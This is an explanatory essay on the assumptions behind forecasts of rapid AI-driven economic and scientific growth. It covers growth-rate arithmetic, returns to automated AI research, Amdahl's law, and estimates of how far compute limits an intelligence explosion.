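# Assumptions behind forecasts of rapid AI-driven scientific and economic progress

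## What the forecasts predict and what they take for granted

Some forecasters expect artificial intelligence (AI) to compress decades of scientific progress into a few years, or to push economic growth above 10% a year. Either would be a sharp break with the past. Output per person in the world's leading economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900 with no sign of speeding up, as Tom Davidson noted in a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Forecasters who expect a break usually argue that AI systems will take over the work of designing better AI systems, that the better systems will speed up the rest of science, and that the new technology will raise gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year. People who build AI tend to find this argument more persuasive than economists do.

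### The range of predictions

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could bring economic growth of 10 to 15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that growth could reach 30% a year "and beyond" in the decade ahead. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. The economists Moll and Imas (2026) quote all three in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* and disagree with them. They take Douglas to mean growth of 100% a year, but the rate depends on how long each doubling takes. If the economy doubled every five years, it would grow by about 15% a year, and Douglas's forecast would be close to Amodei's.

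Moll and Imas expect AI's abilities to keep rising fast, but they call growth above 10% "extremely unlikely" within the next 10 to 15 years. They offer 4 to 5% as a more reasonable baseline, though they avoid calling it a forecast. Amodei's estimates have varied a little, and in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel he gave 10 to 20%. He worried that Silicon Valley might grow at 50% while most other places grew little faster than they do now.

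Published estimates vary even more widely. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) tabulates 14 of them, in which AI adds between 0.07 and 30 percentage points to annual growth. The lowest comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would affect 4.6% of all work tasks within ten years and save about 27% of the labour cost of each. Those savings are very small relative to the whole economy, and his calculation does not include faster invention. The highest comes from running GATE, an economic model built by the research institute Epoch AI, at its default settings. GATE's lead author, Ege Erdil, wrote that he does not personally predict 30% average growth in the US over the next ten years.

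Readers can also mistake scenarios for forecasts. In September 2026 Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* set out three scenarios, in which US GDP in 2030 is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32.4% higher than it would be without AI. Growth reaches 15% a year only in the third, which Anthropic says would probably require AI that improves itself and that businesses adopt quickly. Some of the economists who reviewed a draft considered this case more a thought experiment than a scenario. A month later, at the IMF and World Bank meetings, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark cited the third scenario's $44 trillion figure and called it "very outlandish". The News International reported the figure in *AI could boost US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030* (2026), which said that Anthropic's model "forecasts" it.

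AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents an even more extreme scenario, with 50% growth in 2032 and an average of 100% through 2037. AI Futures Project describes *AI 2040* as a recommendation, not a prediction. Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* criticizes these growth figures.

Other forecasts concern science and make no claim about GDP. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI that can do the work of human researchers would drive a century of technological progress in a decade. Aschenbrenner's best-known claim is narrower. He predicts a decade of progress in AI algorithms within a year. Either forecast could come true even if GDP growth stayed below 10% a year.

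### Growth rates and levels

Growth rates are hard to judge intuitively because they compound. Moll and Imas suggest first asking how much richer a country will be in 15 years, then calculating the annual rate. If output multiplies by M over T years, the annual growth rate is M^(1/T) − 1. Becoming twice as rich in 15 years requires growth of 4.7% a year, and becoming ten times as rich requires 16.6%. The formula can also be rearranged to show how many times output would multiply at the growth rates in headline forecasts.

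| Annual growth | Size of economy after 15 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 times today's | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 51 times | 2,600 times |
| 100% | 33,000 times | 1 billion times |

The table assumes that growth jumps to its new rate at once. If growth instead stays at 2% for the first five years, doubling by year 15 requires growth of about 6% a year over the remaining ten, and a tenfold rise requires almost 25% a year.

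In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate on AI and growth, the researcher Tamay Besiroglu pointed out that double-digit growth has happened many times as "catch-up growth", when a poorer country adopts technology that already exists elsewhere. A country at the technological frontier would have to invent the technology itself, so the argument that it could grow this fast depends heavily on research.

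It also matters whether AI raises output once or raises growth permanently. If AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive and their work is 60% of the economy, output ends up 18% higher, according to one calculation in Cunningham's collection. If that gain arrives over ten years, it adds about 1.7 percentage points to annual growth during that decade and nothing afterward. Sustained growth of 10% or more requires large new gains every year, which no single round of automation can supply.

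### The chain from agents to output

Aschenbrenner laid out most of the steps in the argument for rapid AI-driven progress in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives a more cautious version of the early steps. Combined and extended to GDP, the argument has six steps, each with its own premise.

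1. AI agents, meaning systems that act over many steps with little supervision, finish long tasks reliably. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days. Research projects last months. The premise is that agents catch their own errors faster than errors accumulate as the work gets longer.

2. Many copies run at once. A company that has trained one capable model can run as many copies as its chips allow: the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, by Chan and colleagues' estimate for a single developer, or perhaps 100 million by Aschenbrenner's. For the number to matter, research must split into that many different useful parts (its parallelizability), and the copies must not duplicate each other's work or pass mistakes along.

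3. AI research speeds up. Researchers test ideas by training models, which uses experimental compute, and a new copy of an AI researcher brings no chips with it. So this link requires either enough computing power or much better use of it, and new ideas must not become harder to find faster than the workforce grows. If it holds strongly enough, the result is an intelligence explosion: an AI-driven speed-up that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

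4. Better AI speeds up other science. Here the premise is that someone can shorten the physical parts of research, such as growing cells or running a clinical trial, or do without them. Chan and colleagues, who take an intelligence explosion seriously, allow that even AI superhuman at everything might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for special materials and regulation all take time.

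5. The new technology spreads. Firms have to buy it and reorganise around it, and regulators have to approve it. Amodei expects this to go faster than anything before but "not infinitely fast", and he gave Patel the example of the Covid vaccine, which took a year and a half to reach everyone.

6. Output grows. Whatever AI makes cheap must be a large part of what people go on paying for, and the work and materials that stay scarce must not hold back the rest. Moll and Imas break this end of the argument into five assumptions, all of which they think double-digit growth requires.

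If each of the six premises had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, all six would hold about 26% of the time. This estimate is too pessimistic in one respect, because the premises are not independent. An agent that makes fewer errors also works better in a team and uses scarce chips more carefully. And if a premise holds only in part, progress may slow without stopping. Amodei's forecast of 10 to 20% is roughly what remains of a much more explosive one after he allows for slow diffusion.

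Not every forecast depends on every link in the chain. Aschenbrenner wrote, "We don't need to automate everything—just AI research", and the first three links are enough for his claim that AI could far surpass human ability within a year or so. Slow clinical trials don't count against that claim, but they do count against his forecast of 30% growth.

Fast growth could also come without an intelligence explosion. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) start from AI that can broadly replace human labour. Human populations grow slowly, but an AI workforce can grow as fast as investors build computers to run it, and a larger workforce also produces more ideas. On their analysis, that could raise growth about tenfold, even if AI never speeds up its own development. Their argument depends on the second link and the last two, and on a very strong form of the first, in which AI can do nearly everyone's job.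 Acemoglu's low estimate doesn't depend on the research links either, but it starts from AI that does a small share of existing tasks.

### Substitutes, complements and Amdahl's law

Much of the disagreement is about what happens when one input becomes very plentiful and the others do not. Economists measure this with an elasticity, the percentage change in output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. If a bakery hires 1% more bakers, buys no new ovens and bakes 0.6% more bread, the elasticity of bread with respect to bakers is 0.6.

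The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. Bakers and kneading machines are substitutes, since a shop short of one can use more of the other. Bakers and ovens are complements, so a shop with a single oven gains nothing from a hundredth baker. When σ is near 0, the scarcer input limits output, but when σ is above 1, the abundant input can replace the scarce one.

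A standard formula shows how much output depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. With two equally important inputs A and B, output is (½A^ρ + ½B^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. If both inputs start at 1 and A rises to 100 while B stays fixed, output barely changes when σ is near 0. At σ = 0.5 it roughly doubles, and no further increase in A can raise it beyond double. At σ = 1, where the formula becomes √A × √B, output rises tenfold, and at σ = 2 it rises about thirtyfold. If A is AI researchers and B is the chips they run experiments on, two people who agree on how many AI researchers there will be can still differ by a factor of 15 about how much research gets done, if one assumes σ = 0.5 and the other σ = 2.

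Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering, applies the same thinking to time. If a fraction f of a job runs s times faster and the remainder runs as before, then

speed-up = 1/((1 − f) + f/s).

Take a job of 100 hours in which AI does 90 hours' worth of the work 100 times faster. Those 90 hours shrink to 54 minutes, the other 10 hours stay as they were, and the whole job takes 10.9 hours. That is about 9 times faster. If the AI were infinitely fast the job would still take 10 hours, so the speed-up can never pass 10. (Algebraically this is the formula above with σ = 0.5, and with f as the weight on the fast part.)

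Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applied Amdahl's law to whole fields. If AI can address 90% of what slows down pure mathematics, the field can speed up at most tenfold. For commercial aviation, which needs prototypes, safety certification and factories, Duraisamy guessed 30%, which limits the speedup to about 1.4 times. The percentages are unmeasured illustrations, but mathematics would still have the higher limit even if either figure were considerably wrong.

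The law also applies within AI research. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by some of the people behind *AI 2040*, a "superhuman coder" makes AI progress five times faster. To get that speedup through automation alone, at least 80% of the whole process would have to take no time. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* objects that engineers spend much of their time on work other than coding, and that progress also depends on chips and data. If so, a fivefold speedup would require automating far more than coding, or AI that is better than people at choosing experiments.

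Amdahl's law treats the job as fixed, which Duraisamy concedes is a weakness. A capable enough AI might find a method that skips the slow step, which would raise f. Optimists about physical research are mostly betting on this, and the formula can't be used to determine whether they are right.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Economic models work out what follows from a set of assumptions. They are good for finding which assumption most affects the result, but they cannot establish that any of the assumptions is true. Historical data helps to estimate some of the numbers, such as how much more research each new advance has required. All of that data comes from research done by people, so applying it to AI means extrapolating a long way.

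Controlled experiments give better evidence of cause and effect because researchers can change one thing at a time, for example when they give agents tasks of known length or compare one agent with a team. But experimenters prefer tasks a computer can score, and much research can't be scored that way.

The companies automating AI research are in the best position to observe the process. Their records cover real work at full scale, but each company chooses what to count and what to publish. Chan and colleagues note that outsiders still lack basic figures, such as how companies divide research spending among staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI systems that do research.

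Impressions from inside a company are weaker evidence than its records. Patel asked Amodei about a 2025 study in which experienced software developers felt more productive with AI tools but got about 20% less done. Amodei replied that Anthropic is under too much commercial pressure to fool itself, and that the productivity shows up in new models every few months. But those models also reflect more chips and more staff, so we can't tell from their release how much the tools contributed.

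Field evidence from laboratories and clinics can show how long the physical steps take now and which of them AI has already shortened. It is less useful for predicting which steps a far more capable system could avoid. Surveys and bets record what people believe, and until the forecast date passes and shows who was right, they are evidence about the forecasters more than about the economy.

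## Growth theory: when automated research speeds itself up

Whether automated AI research speeds up or peters out depends on whether the AI workforce grows faster than new ideas become harder to find. Most attempts to answer this question start from a model the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. He designed it for whole economies, where the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year.

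### The idea-production equation

Applied to AI, the model is a single equation, which Chan and colleagues write as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is software quality. Researchers usually measure it by algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute that a given level of AI capability requires. If this year's methods need a third of the compute that last year's needed for the same result, A has tripled. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the speed at which A rises. E is research effort, such as the number of people or equivalent AI systems doing the research.

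The exponent λ describes how the speed of progress changes when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.75, they are only about 1.7 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls this the "stepping-on-toes effect" and the effect behind the other exponent, β, "fishing-out".

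The role of β is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate of software quality:

growth rate = E^λ / A^β

If β is 1 and the research staff stays the same size, each doubling of A halves the growth rate, because the easier discoveries have already been made. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad gives an example from medicine, where a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.

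The growth rate stays steady only if E^λ rises as fast as A^β, which means that A grows λ/β times as fast as E. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research effort. If research effort doubles and software quality doubles twice as a result, r is 2. This suggests estimating r from history by dividing the growth rate of software quality by the growth rate of research effort.

### Closing the loop

As long as people do the research, E depends on how many of them companies hire. Once AI does all of it, E depends on A. Chan and colleagues describe two ways this could work. Software progress could make AI systems cheaper to run, so that when A doubles, the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. Or it could make training more efficient, so that the same chips produce a more capable system. In the second case they have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion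 to A, which they call "potentially questionable". Either way E = kA, where k is a constant, and the equation becomes

growth rate = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, meaning r is above 1, every improvement in A raises the growth rate, which brings the next improvement sooner. If r equals 1, the growth rate stays constant, and if r is below 1, it falls.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, AI becomes twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the next takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two AIs need three months to write six papers, and four AIs need four and a half months to write 18, so progress slows. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many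 papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and infinitely many doublings would take eight months in total. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the second the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty does. The corresponding values of r are about 0.6 and 1.7.

Progress can be fast at first even when r is below 1. In another of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, yet software improves about thirtyfold in under a year. Forethought's rough guess is that this would match the current yearly gain from better software, better chips and higher spending combined.

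### Historical estimates of r

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest is for language models, with a 90% credible interval of about 1.1 to 3.2. The intervals for the other two fields include values well below 1, and the wider one runs from 0.4 to 2.7.

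Estimates vary even more across related fields. Forethought collected earlier central estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems.

Returns look much weaker in the economy as a whole. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) estimated a β of 3.1 for 1930 to 2015, assuming that λ is 1. That makes r about 0.3, and means research effort had to rise almost ninefold for productivity to double. Forethought notes in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that Bloom and colleagues' estimate of β falls to 2.4 if λ is ¾, which leaves r nearly unchanged. If AI software had returns like these, any acceleration from automated research would quickly fade.

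Computer chips are an exception. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, meaning that it took 18 times as much effort to keep chip capacity doubling about every two years. Capacity doubled roughly 21 times over that period while effort doubled only about four times, so r comes out at around 5. Forethought reports values of 5 to 7 for computer hardware but warns that they may be too high. Thorstad cites the fall in productivity as a reason to doubt an intelligence explosion, but ideas can get much harder to find while r stays far above 1. Chip progress didn't run away because people, whose numbers grew slowly, still did most of the research.

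The hardware figures also overstate r for the case where AI researchers multiply on a fixed stock of chips. Chan and colleagues point out that Bloom and colleagues measured effort in money, which buys equipment as well as labour; r is lower when only labour grows.

### Tenfold faster progress in 17 months

Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's results to work out how quickly progress could accelerate. Averaging over the three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. The growth rate is then proportional to A^0.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long as the last.

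For progress to become ten times faster, A has to double log₂(10)/0.39 times, which is about 8.5. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine. They take 4.5 months for the first doubling, a recent estimate of how long software progress now takes to double training efficiency. The second doubling takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and the ninth about two weeks. All nine add up to

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

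At that point, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The calculation starts at today's pace, which is cautious because it leaves out any jump when millions of AI researchers first start work. But its λ of 1.40 is not cautious. It means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, and Ho and Whitfill call values above 1 unrealistic. They hope that the ratio λ/β is still about right even though the data can't determine either exponent. But the timetable depends on the difference between λ and β, and shrinking both in proportion until λ is 1 would stretch the 17 months to about 23.

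### More researchers or better ones

Assuming that E = kA means treating a better AI researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would be better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

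Tadepalli's own model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it gets out of each chip on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the automated workforce doesn't grow. Self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps speeding up without more chips or people, therefore needs returns above 1 on both. It can happen without full automation, as long as the share of work left to people shrinks fast enough.

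Tadepalli estimates capability returns at 3.45, based on how quickly the length of tasks AI can complete has grown, and efficiency returns at only 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations. The result depends most on how fast efficiency is improving, and published estimates of that differ by a factor of ten. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

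### A feedback loop with three links

Neither approach establishes whether today's partly automated research is already close to the threshold. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to find out by tracing a feedback loop in which more research effort improves algorithms, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. Each link has an elasticity, and acceleration is self-sustaining if the product of the three elasticities is above 1.

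They use the ratio r for the link from research to algorithms, but count computing power as well as people as research effort. Algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year, so they set this elasticity at 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. Based on how scores have risen with training compute, they estimate that a 1% improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 points.

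A 1% increase in research effort makes algorithms 1% better, which adds 0.065 points to the index. To keep the loop going, those 0.065 points have to increase research effort by at least another 1%, or about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from the older model to the newer one would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

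Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point. They start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If AI now makes engineers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported in a survey, each point multiplied productivity by the sixteenth root of 4, or about 1.09. At that rate, a 1% increase in research effort leads to a further increase of only 0.6%, so each round of feedback is smaller than the last. To reach the threshold over those 16 points, AI would have had to make research at least nine or ten times as productive.

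The 9% is probably too high as an average for the period, because Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and an engineer who works four times faster doesn't make the whole research process four times faster. But the gain from one more point today may well be larger than the average since early 2025, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising.

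The 15% threshold is uncertain too. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but one of the listed estimates is a tenfold increase. With that estimate, the same formula gives a threshold of about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough to sustain acceleration. In a note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They are least certain about how AI capabilities affect the rate of algorithmic progress. The calculation is therefore only weak evidence that self-sustaining acceleration hadn't begun by mid-2026, and it provides very little evidence about 2027.

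### Narrow acceleration and temporary spurts

Even a loop that passes the threshold might not speed up much outside AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones feed back into the loop. AI could become far better than people at tuning training code, where a computer can check each result within hours, but remain mediocre at work where good data is scarce and success is hard to measure.

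They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would probably extend to mathematics and software, which are also easy to check, but not to messier fields. A narrow system might still produce something with wider uses, such as a way for models to learn new jobs from very few examples. But forecasts of GDP growth or faster medicine also require a broad acceleration, which a high r does not imply.

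Acceleration could also be brief. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. By Amdahl's law, AI can reduce the total compute by at most half until someone improves the other process. Some improvements also have a fixed limit. If the low-level code that runs on the chips already achieves 50% of the maximum efficiency, it can improve only twofold. In either case, AI progress would speed up for a while and then slow again, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt".

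There is some small-scale evidence of this pattern. METR researchers had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress had roughly levelled off by the time a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Spending on human labour kept producing improvements for longer. This was one optimization task, and the curve for the agents came from a single run, so it is only weak evidence about AI research in general.

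### Weaknesses in the estimates

Nobody has a direct measure of research effort. Ho and Whitfill counted published papers, which leaves out much of the work inside companies. The count also misses ideas from other fields, such as "residual connections", which language models rely on but which came largely from computer vision.

Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from OpenAI's spending on computing power and its staff numbers from 2022 to 2025, and got a value just under 1. This method ignores research outside the company, which probably grew more slowly, so the true value could be higher. But r could also be much lower in an intelligence explosion. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if computing power makes up about two-thirds of research input and stops growing, the effective r falls to a third of its value, which is below 1 in every field they studied.

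It is also hard to tell how much of the past progress in software came from research, because training compute was growing very quickly at the same time. Some algorithms, such as the transformer behind modern language models, bring large gains with a lot of compute but fairly small gains with little. Chan and colleagues warn that historical data could therefore overstate r for a period when compute is fixed.

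Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case, in which capability equals compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and compute. With 10 units of compute, raising algorithm quality from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. They also offer a reason for optimism. Companies may have developed algorithms that suit large scale because they expected more compute each year, and they might look for different ones if the supply were fixed.

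One bias, however, lowers most estimates of r, because they leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better tools and better fine-tuning. Forethought accounted for these gains and for fixed hardware, and estimated a range of about 0.5 to 2. It's hard to justify a much narrower range with the data available to outsiders.

The hardest problem is extrapolation. Economists have tested the Jones model on growth of a few percent a year, but growth in an intelligence explosion would be hundreds of times faster. The model's equation puts no limit on how much research can happen at once, but Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many researchers as good as Alec Radford couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish.

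The value of r can't stay above 1 forever either, since there must be some limit to what software can do on a fixed set of chips. Thorstad recalls a 1960 model in which the human population grew faster and faster until it became infinite in 2026. The model had fitted past growth well, but the UN now expects the population to level off at around 11 billion. An intelligence explosion could still go a long way before reaching its limit, and nobody knows how far away that limit is.

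If the doublings in Chan and colleagues' example keep getting shorter at the same rate, software quality becomes infinite after about 19 months, less than two months after progress reaches ten times its present speed. Ord shows that this can't happen if each trip around the feedback loop takes some minimum time, however large the improvements are, though growth could still be faster than exponential. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and by the third doubling the example allows less time than that. To stay on schedule, AI researchers would have to make training runs much shorter or find most of their improvements without them.

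## Bottlenecks in AI research: computing power and tasks AI cannot do

The growth models in the last section mostly combine people and compute into one quantity, research effort, so they don't show what happens when the number of AI researchers grows but the supply of chips for their experiments does not. AI may also be unable to do some parts of research at all, which would make people the scarce input. In both cases the outcome depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution.

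### How fixed compute limits unlimited labour

Economists usually model two inputs with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. It is the formula for A and B from the first section, now with K for experimental compute, L for research labour and γ for the weight on compute:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is research effort, and K, L and F all equal 1 today. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as L grows. With infinitely many AI researchers, only the compute term remains, and F reaches a ceiling of γ^(1/ρ) times today's level. If σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling.

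Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the ceiling for equal weights. The ceiling is much lower if compute has a weight of two-thirds, as in Ho and Whitfill's example.

| σ | ρ | Ceiling, equal weights | Ceiling, two-thirds weight on compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1 | 2 times today's pace | 1.5 times |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 4 times | 2.3 times |
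| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 times | 7.6 times |
| 0.87 | −0.15 | 102 times | 15 times |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 1,024 times | 58 times |
| 1 | 0 | none | none |

Raising σ from 0.83 to 0.91 raises the ceiling from 32 to over 1,000, so knowing σ to within 0.1, which is normally good precision in economics, isn't nearly enough here.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines when software progress on a fixed stock of chips can become explosive. The answer depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, and on r, the returns to research effort. If σ is above 1, AI labour can replace the missing compute, and r only has to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight has to exceed 1. If σ is below 1, research effort levels off at a ceiling while ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress slows again. This would not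 hold if ideas got easier to find as software improved, but then human researchers could cause an explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. Barring that exception, a ceiling rules out self-sustaining acceleration, though even temporary progress at 30 times today's pace would be extraordinary.

### Estimating σ from company spending

Whitfill and Wu tried to infer σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period chips became much cheaper relative to salaries. A company that minimises its costs will respond by using more compute per employee, and the size of the response reveals σ:

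ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

Here H is the number of staff, w the average wage and p the price of a unit of compute. If p halved while wages stayed the same, the company would use 1.4 times as much compute per employee at σ = 0.5, twice as much at σ = 1, and six times as much at σ = 2.58.

Whitfill and Wu's data involved a lot of guesswork. Headcounts came from the business database PitchBook, which doesn't separate researchers from operations staff. Wages came from the accounts of DeepMind and OpenAI for the years when those were available, and otherwise from job postings, news reports and salary websites. For compute prices, they used rental rates for the chips each company was probably running. Their only figure for research compute came from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every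 year. They also assumed that AI itself did no research before 2025.

The estimate of σ is 2.58, based on 27 yearly observations and adjusted for lasting differences between the companies. Its standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. If the estimate is right, compute and labour are strong substitutes, and a shortage of chips wouldn't stop an intelligence explosion.

### Why counting experiments reverses the result

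The largest models grow every year, and an idea that works on a tiny model may fail on a huge one, so research may depend on near-frontier experiments, which are training runs comparable in size to the largest models. Whitfill and Wu then repeated their estimate, changing only K, which became the number of such experiments a company could run. This number is proportional to the company's research compute divided by its training compute. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. Their theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

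Both versions start from the fact that compute took a growing share of spending. Raw compute got cheaper during those years. When a company spends a growing share of its budget on something that is getting cheaper, it is using more of it in place of other things, so compute and labor are substitutes. But training runs grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. A company that spends a growing share on something that is getting more expensive evidently can't do without it, so experiments and labor are complements. The conclusion therefore depends on whether researchers need a unit of compute or an experiment.

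The gap between the two versions remained in several checks. DeepMind's data alone, which has the best wage records, gave 2.30 and −0.01, and data from 2020 onwards gave 1.49 and −0.77. However, a different way of calculating compute prices lowered the raw-compute estimate to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe this as qualitatively similar, but an estimate below 1 would imply a ceiling, although a distant one (roughly 300 times today's pace with equal weights). The standard error is 0.1, so the estimate can't be distinguished from 1.

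The assumed ratio of one third is a bigger problem, especially for the near-frontier version. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, and the estimate depends only on how headcount moved with prices and the size of training runs. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that it could be "badly wrong" if the true ratio changed over time. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. That would make research compute about nine times training compute, not a third of it, although the two figures may count different things as training. An error of the same size in every year would leave σ unaffected. But if sources disagree this much about one company in one year, it's hard to be confident that the ratio held steady for a decade.

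Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the versions. The raw-compute version uses better data, but adding the size of training runs to the regression completely changed the estimate, which shouldn't have happened if that version were correct. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive and suggest that a company could give its teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

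### Smaller and better experiments

Forethought was answering an earlier version of the objection, in which researchers at Epoch AI took a σ of 0.7 from US manufacturing. With equal weights, that value would limit AI progress to about six times today's pace, even with infinitely many AI researchers. Forethought considers any ceiling below 10 times today's pace implausible and is doubtful about ceilings below 30. Abundant researchers could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of the software, and most of these options have no equivalent in a washing machine factory.

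Forethought also doubts that economists' estimates of σ would apply to an intelligence explosion. Those estimates typically come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. They also account only for adding workers, whereas AI researchers may become smarter and faster as well. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers gave a median guess that AI progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as their company's best.

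For these reasons Forethought puts ρ between −0.2 and 0, or σ between about 0.83 and 1. It concludes that compute probably wouldn't slow an intelligence explosion until its late stages, but that is somewhat too generous if σ is near the lower end of this range. With equal weights and 1,000 times today's research labour, the CES formula gives progress 32 times faster at σ = 1 but only 10 times faster at σ = 0.83. With 100,000 times the labour, the figures are 316 and 20. Forethought based the range on judgement, mostly about what abundant researchers could do, and no measurement contradicts a sceptic who thinks a ceiling of 6 is realistic.

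The need for near-frontier experiments is a harder objection to answer, but Forethought has a good historical argument against it. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen considerably over the past ten years. If σ were close to zero for such experiments, algorithmic progress should have slowed. Forethought sees no such slowdown, and expects researchers to keep learning about large models from small ones. Even so, it gives only a 10 to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) 100,000-fold in under a year.

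### Gains that appear only at large scale

The historical argument is weaker if larger training runs produced part of the measured progress. Cunningham and colleagues report estimates by Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) for pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Algorithmic efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models, but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale. Over ten years, those rates compound to about 9,500-fold and 58-fold. Much of the benefit of better algorithms was available only to companies that were also using far more compute.

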